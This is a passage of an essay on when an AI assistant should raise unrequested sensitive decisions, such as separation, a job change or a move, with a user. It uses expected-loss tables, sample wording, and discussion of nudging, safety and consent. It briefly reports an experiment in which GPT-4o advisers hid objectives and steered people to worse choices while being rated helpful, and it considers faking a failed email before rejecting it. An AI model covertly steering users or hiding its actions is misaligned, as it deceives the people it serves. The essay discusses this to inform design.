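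Suppose Ana adds to her question about rents that she sometimes imagines having a place of her own, and that people in the first group are four times as likely as everyone else to write this. The odds of 1 to 4 become 4 to 4, and *p* rises to 50%. The expected losses are now 3 for silence, 2 for a question and 4 for naming, so the assistant asks. For *p* to pass 70%, the assistant would need another sign that people in the first group are at least 2.3 times as likely as everyone else to give, and that adds to what she has already written.

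Her answer may settle the matter. If she writes that the flat is for her sister, *p* falls close to zero. If she writes that she needs time away from her husband, she has raised the subject herself, so the assistant can discuss it with her.

### Which conclusions survive other losses

Since nobody has measured these losses, it is worth changing them one at a time.

| Change | Stay silent below | Ask up to | At 20% |
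|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 70% | Silent |
| Silence costs 4, not 6 | 50% | 70% | Silent |
| Silence costs 10, not 6 | 12.5% | 70% | Ask |
| A wrong question costs 0.2, not 1 | 6% | 72% | Ask |
| A wrong question costs 4, not 1 | 57% | Never ask | Silent |
| Wrongly naming separation costs 20, not 8 | 25% | 86% | Silent |

The assistant shouldn't name separation at a probability of 20% in any of these cases. Naming it would be the best response only if the harm of a wrong remark about divorce were rated below 1.5, barely above that of a wrong question, and few married people would agree with that rating. The assistant also shouldn't act unless someone thinks that writing to a lawyer behind Ana's back is better for her than talking to her.

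The choice between silence and a question at 20% is much less certain, and it depends a good deal on the question. Asking how many people will live in the flat carries almost no risk, because the assistant needs the answer to give useful rents. This is the case in the fourth row, and the assistant should ask. Asking how things are at home is riskier, and at 20% the assistant should not do it.

In the fifth row, the assistant never asks, and switches from silence to naming the decision at 57%. This could happen in practice, because Harari and Amir found that an unrequested offer of help felt about as threatening as help the AI had already given. Even a polite question may therefore do more harm than it seems to.

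Methods of this kind work well when someone can specify the losses. In *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), agents weighed the expected benefit of a question against the effort of answering it, in tasks such as booking flights and diagnosing illnesses. The agents matched or beat hand-tuned rules. But unlike a flight booking, a marriage has no score, so a developer shouldn't copy the 25% and 70% figures into a product.

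### A husband who reads the message and a million other users

Ana's husband may read what the assistant writes to her. If the assistant asks what she hopes to find in another city, he learns little that he couldn't learn from her own question about rents. But she may face a terrible evening if he reads that she may want to separate, even if the guess is wrong.

This risk adds the same expected loss to naming in both columns. Once that loss reaches 3, as it does with a 3% chance of losing 100, naming is no better than asking, even if the assistant is certain about Ana. An assistant that doesn't know who reads her messages therefore has a strong reason to only ask a question, and to let her choose when and where to discuss anything more explicit.

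The calculation so far has covered only Ana, but a company sets one policy for all its users. In the earlier illustration, an assistant with a million users would flag 120,000 of them, of whom 24,000 were weighing separation. If all 24,000 would welcome the subject, the total losses are 144,000 for staying silent, 168,000 for asking an open question and 768,000 for naming the decision. The options rank in the same order as they did for Ana because each total is her expected loss multiplied by 120,000.

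Scale also matters because a company that sets one of the losses wrongly repeats the same mistake with every flagged user, while friends who misjudge each other's marriages make different mistakes. A policy also affects people who never receive a remark, whereas one friend's tactful question doesn't make a whole town more guarded. Suppose silence carries a loss of 10, so that asking would reduce the total loss among flagged users by 72,000. If the policy became known and made each of the other 880,000 users slightly more guarded with the assistant, at a loss of 0.1 each, it would add a loss of 88,000, and the company would do better not to adopt the policy.

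### Hidden and open nudges

The assistant could avoid an awkward conversation by nudging Ana towards a flat of her own, but a hidden nudge is hard to justify even if its effect is small. The trials described earlier leave it unclear how much effect the average nudge has.

In *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility*, De Marco and Douglas (2023) separate three things a person might know about a nudge. Ana can see that one-bedroom flats come first. She may also know that people tend to click on whatever comes first. But she can't see that the assistant chose the order because of a guess about her marriage. Unless the assistant tells her, she can't correct the guess or complain to the company about it.

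Hidden aims can also have large effects. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) cites an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which GPT-4o advisers hid an objective from the people they advised. People's odds of choosing the worse option rose five- to eightfold, yet they still rated the advisers as helpful. If one person in five would have chosen badly anyway, a fivefold rise in the odds takes that to 56%. Unlike these advisers, Ana's assistant isn't trying to work against the user's interests. But if its guess about Ana is wrong, it may do so unknowingly, and her satisfaction won't reveal the mistake.

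Some hidden nudges are easy to resist because the person already knows what they want. De Marco and Douglas describe Jacob, whose boss has secretly had the cafeteria put unhealthy snacks at eye level. Jacob has avoided such food for years, so he looks for something healthier and takes that, without suspecting a nudge. If Ana needs two bedrooms for herself and her sister, she will scroll past the small flats just as easily. But the assistant would be nudging her about a question she may not have settled, possibly late at night when she is worn out. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* defines online manipulation as covert influence that targets and exploits weaknesses in how a person decides, and a nudge timed for such a night would come close to meeting that definition.

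It isn't enough for the company to be willing to defend its nudges in public. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised nudging, borrowed a similar test, the publicity test, from the philosopher John Rawls and applied it to governments. An AI company could announce in its terms of service that it arranges results according to what it thinks users want, and Ana would still know nothing about her own list. As De Marco and Douglas note, Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch think governments should actually inform people of efforts to shape their choices, even if the nudges then work less well. *Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice* also argues that passing the publicity test doesn't by itself make a nudge acceptable.

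A declared nudge can be acceptable if it serves an aim that Ana has stated. Sunstein, in *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, compares nudges to GPS devices and says they should make people better off "as judged by themselves". A GPS steers drivers to a destination they have entered. If Ana has said that she is moving out and wants to view a flat this month, the assistant can put flats with viewings this week at the top, tell her so and offer to switch back to sorting by price. If she hasn't stated an aim, declaring the nudge doesn't solve the problem. The assistant would have to tell her that it has put small flats first because it thinks she may leave her husband, and that would be naming the decision.

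Telling someone about a nudge may not remove its effect either. *Transparency and Nudging* (2024) notes that some nudges work through mechanisms people find hard to observe in themselves. Ana can easily reorder a list, but the effect of seeing photographs of peaceful one-person kitchens for a week is harder to undo, even if the assistant has told her why she is seeing them.

*Brave New World?* (Sunstein, 2025) is more hopeful about AI "choice engines", which could help consumers overcome a lack of information and their own biases while leaving them free to choose. In a draft of the same paper, Sunstein (2024) also warns that self-interested designers might exploit those biases. The case for choice engines seems strongest for purchases such as a fridge, where most buyers want low running costs and can check them on the bill. An agent whose maker earns a commission on rentals shouldn't nudge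 Ana towards a flat unless it tells her about the commission.

It also matters who controls the nudger. *Power to Nudge* responds to the objection that far-reaching powers to nudge give governments a kind of power that citizens can't control, arguing that transparency and democratic control can prevent this. But Ana has no vote on how a company's assistant nudges her, so her only remedy is to cancel her subscription. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) argues that nudging at the scale of AI threatens autonomy, and proposes that assistants encourage open-ended, Socratic inquiry. That is a better model, although questions can also steer people, as Socrates's famously did.

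### What the assistant could say

The table gives sample wording for three people. Ana has asked about rents. The second wants help with a message to a manager about missing another Monday, and the third with a letter to a landlord about noise.

| Response | A marriage | A job | A move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | "Here are the rents by district, for one, two and three bedrooms." | "Here is a short message to your manager." | "Here is the letter to your landlord." |
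| Ask | "Here are the rents. What are you hoping to find there?" | "Here is the message. Is there anything else about this week I could help with?" | "Here is the letter. What would make living there better for you?" |
| Name the decision | "A separate thought, and I may be wrong. You've asked for help with several apologies to your husband, and now about flats. If you're considering living apart, I can help you think it through. If not, I won't bring it up again." | "I may have misread this. It's the fourth Monday since May, and you said you dread Sundays. Would you like to think about changing jobs, or about what might make this one easier? If not, I'll leave it there." | "This is your third letter about the noise, and you've said you miss Leeds. Are you thinking of moving back, or do you just want some quiet? I'm happy to stick to the letter." |
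| Nudge openly, towards a stated aim | "You said you want to view a flat this month, so I've put this week's viewings first. I can sort by price instead." | "You said you want to apply for two jobs a week, so new openings come first in your summary. You can turn this off." | "You said you want to be in Leeds by spring, so I've put flats available before April first. I can show the rest too." |
| Act, on request | "Here is the email to the solicitor that you asked for. Shall I send it?" | "Your resignation letter is ready. I'll send it only if you tell me to." | "You asked me to give notice on your flat. You may not be able to withdraw it. Shall I send it?" |

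When the assistant names a decision, it admits that it may be wrong, says what prompted the thought and makes it easy to say no. It doesn't tell the person to leave. The sample remarks about the job and the move also mention less drastic options, because someone who dreads Sundays may need a new manager more than a new employer.

Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026) suggests a similar opening, "One thing that I'll flag separately", so that the assistant doesn't disguise the remark as part of the answer. In one of its examples, a product manager mentions an itch to do something else, and the assistant asks what is driving it and offers possibilities such as boredom, money and a wish for more meaningful work. Offering possibilities works there because the product manager has already mentioned the itch. A list of Ana's possible reasons for wanting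 a flat would have to include separation, so the question would no longer be open.

An assistant can also be too vague. Guo, He and Quan (2026), in *Before Bringing It Up*, interviewed users of AI companions and wrote a procedure for using memories in conversation. In one test case, a user sleeps badly because of "that thing", and the assistant knows of two possible causes, a delayed project and a lease renewal. A model following the procedure replied that it couldn't tell which event the user meant, but it could have mentioned both. An assistant that has helped Ana with apologies all year shouldn't pretend to have forgotten them when she refers to "the usual trouble".

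### Timing, reasons and taking no for an answer

LookOut waited before offering help, and waited longer after long emails, because Horvitz had found that people want time to read first. Newer systems must also decide when to speak, but they have far more information to use. *MemoProAgent* (2026) tests assistants that watch video from the user's point of view, search about a year of memories and decide at each moment whether to speak. The obvious time to remind users to buy something is when they are in the shop, but there is no obvious time for a remark about their marriage, though some times are clearly bad.

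One of Guo and colleagues' interviewees was happily singing karaoke when a companion asked, "are you okay?", because the interviewee had been in a low mood two days before. Ana's assistant should answer her question about rents first, then ask any question of its own, in a conversation she started. It shouldn't send the question as a notification, which someone else might see if her phone is lying on the kitchen table. It also shouldn't ask just after a quarrel, which would influence her answer.

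If the assistant names the decision, it should say which messages prompted it to do so, as the sample wording does, so that Ana can explain them. If it asks an open question instead, Guo and colleagues advise asking only one, which should be easy to decline and shouldn't reveal the remembered content, because even a request for permission can be an unwelcome reminder. "May I ask about your marriage?" would reveal that content. If Ana wants to know why the assistant asked about her plans, it should answer truthfully and completely.

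When the user said "not now" or "go away", LookOut's animated character nodded and disappeared. If the user didn't reply, it gestured apologetically and disappeared. Ana's assistant should likewise treat an ignored question as a no. *p* requires both that she is weighing separation and that she wants to talk about it. Her silence lowers *p* whichever of these is false, so the assistant doesn't need to work out which.

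Guo and colleagues add that an assistant told not to mention something shouldn't hint at it or use it covertly either. So if Ana declines, the assistant should stop letting its guess influence her list of flats. It can return to the subject when she does, or if she later needs a fact about separation to understand a document she is about to sign. In comparisons judged by two language models, replies written under the procedure beat those written under brief rules by net margins of 15 and 23 percentage points, but users have not yet rated the replies.

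### If there are signs of violence

Suppose instead that Ana asks how to cover a bruise before work and mentions that she has to be home by six or there will be trouble. The assistant now has to consider whether she is in danger, which is more urgent than whether she wants a divorce. The losses from a wrong choice also change.

Let *q* be the probability that she is in danger. Suppose that if she is, silence causes 60 units of harm and asking directly about her safety causes 20. If she is safe, silence causes none and asking causes 2. Asking causes less expected harm when 20*q* + 2(1 − *q*) is less than 60*q*, which is true for any *q* above about 5%. The bruise and the curfew together probably put *q* well above that.

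A violent husband may also read the question. If that would add another 100 to the harm, a 10% chance that he sees it raises the threshold for asking only to about 6%. At a 40% chance, asking is no better than silence, however sure the assistant is. The assistant should therefore first find out who can see the conversation, which it can do with an ordinary security question: "Does anyone else use this account or read your messages?" Companies could ask all users this question when they set up an assistant, so that it wouldn't look suspicious later.

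If the conversation is private, the assistant can ask as directly as a clinician would: "You mentioned a bruise and having to be home by six. Are you safe at home?" If Ana says she isn't safe, the assistant can give her an emergency number, tell her about a helpline and offer to help her make a plan. If she says she fell off her bicycle, it should accept that, and can add once that she can come back to the subject whenever she likes. The assistant doesn't need to bring up separation in either case, because it asked in order to keep her safe, though she may decide to leave once she has a plan.

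### A resignation at four in the morning

In a second variant, Ana has barely slept for five nights and writes faster and more grandly with each message. At four in the morning she tells the assistant to send her resignation immediately. She has now stated what she wants, so the assistant doesn't have to infer it, but it is unclear whether she will still want to resign once she has recovered.

Let *m* be the probability that she is manic and would regret the letter. Sending it now does 50 units of harm if she is and none if she isn't. Holding it until the afternoon does 2 units if she is and 3 if she isn't, mostly in annoyance. Holding it is better when *m* is above about 6%. If she would lose another job by waiting, an unnecessary delay does 30 units of harm instead of 3, and the threshold rises to 38%. It is therefore worth asking about a deadline before anything else.

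The assistant could say: "You've slept very little for five nights, and this letter would be hard to take back. I've saved it but haven't sent it. Could it wait until this afternoon, and could you speak to a doctor or someone you trust before then? You can still send it yourself." This tells her about the delay, and she can get round it in a minute. If the assistant pretended that the email had failed, it would be hiding the delay from her.

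If she had slept well and simply had a risky plan, the assistant should send the letter as soon as she confirmed it.

### Three positions on speaking unasked

Some people will think that an assistant should never raise such a decision unless the user does. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) calls the assistant "fundamentally a tool", and people don't expect a tool to comment on their marriage. The best argument for this rule is that Ana can ask about anything, including rents or the symptoms of depression, without wondering what the assistant will conclude from it. The rule is also easy to check, and it gives companies no way to profit from other people's separations. But it treats all unrequested remarks alike, including those a user needs to hear, such as when she is covering bruises or is about to sign away her half of the house.

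Others think the assistant should speak as a good friend would. Forethought suggests that the assistant should probably raise something if a person of integrity would feel they really ought to mention it. It also suggests asking whether the user would thank the assistant, now or in hindsight. Friends sometimes say what everyone else has avoided, and some people have no friend who would. This is the most attractive of the three positions, but a friend has usually met the husband, can see how Ana reacts and may lose the friendship by being wrong. Hindsight is an unreliable test for a choice that changes people, because Ana might thank the assistant whichever choice she made. A good friend who knew only about the sleep, the apologies, the CV and the rents would also probably ask about the new city and wait.

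The third position is that the assistant may speak only if the user has given permission in advance. LookOut already let its users set the thresholds. Ana might let her assistant be frank about work and ask open questions about where she lives, but tell it to say nothing about her marriage. Such permission reduces the losses, because an unwelcome remark hurts less if she invited frankness. If it halved the loss from a wrong question and from wrongly naming separation, the assistant should ask at 14% or above and name the decision at 54% or above, so at 20% it would now ask.

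Advance permission also has problems. People agree to most things when they set up an app, and someone who ticks a box marked "be honest with me" probably expects remarks about spending. Those who would benefit most may never find the setting, and a controlling husband might see or change it. Consent also goes out of date, so the assistant should check from time to time that it still holds. Guo and colleagues distinguish permission to keep information, to use it in a particular context, and to mention it. Ana should be able to give one without the others. Harari and Amir suggest that systems take more initiative gradually. An assistant could begin with frank remarks about Ana's calendar, so she can see what frankness is like before she allows it on anything more serious.

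Even so, permission is the best of the three standards for deciding when to name a decision, because Ana can give it before there is any guess about her to dispute. Without permission, the assistant should ask only the questions it needs for the task, or an open question if the evidence is fairly strong. It should still speak up about danger and about facts that any competent adviser would mention. The good-friend standard is more useful for deciding how to speak, once the assistant has a reason to.

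People can also use advance permission to protect themselves from decisions they might make on a bad night. Someone with bipolar disorder could tell the assistant, while well, to hold any resignation letter for two days if they have hardly slept, and to remind them to ring their sister. The assistant would then be following their instructions when it delayed the letter, which is much easier to justify than acting on its own opinion of their health.

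### Does silence steer too?

Defenders of nudging reply that nobody can avoid influencing a choice. The Living Library's *Nudging and Choice Architecture* reproduces Sunstein's argument that it is pointless to object to nudging as such, because customs, traditions and even the weather nudge people. A list of flats, for example, has to put one of them first. On this view, an assistant that says nothing about separation nudges people towards staying married, because some unhappy people will stay for longer as a result and the company can foresee this.

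The objection is right that silence has effects, and the calculation already counts them by giving silence a penalty of 6 when Ana is weighing separation. But that doesn't make every way of influencing her equally acceptable. Collins, in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?*, quotes Hausman and Welch's reply that "calculated shaping of choices still imposes the will of one agent on another". Sorting flats by price for everybody affects what Ana clicks on, but the order doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of her marriage. Silence would be objectionable if the assistant used it to keep her married, for example by leaving one-bedroom flats off the list.

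A company worried about the users its assistant stays silent with could help them without guessing who they are. A few times a year, it could tell all its users that the assistant can help them think about a relationship, a job or a move, and that it won't take sides. Ana and a newly married man in another country would see the same message, so neither would have to wonder what prompted it. If this made it easier for Ana to raise the subject herself, silence would do less harm. If that harm fell from 6 to 4, the assistant should stay silent at probabilities up to 50%.
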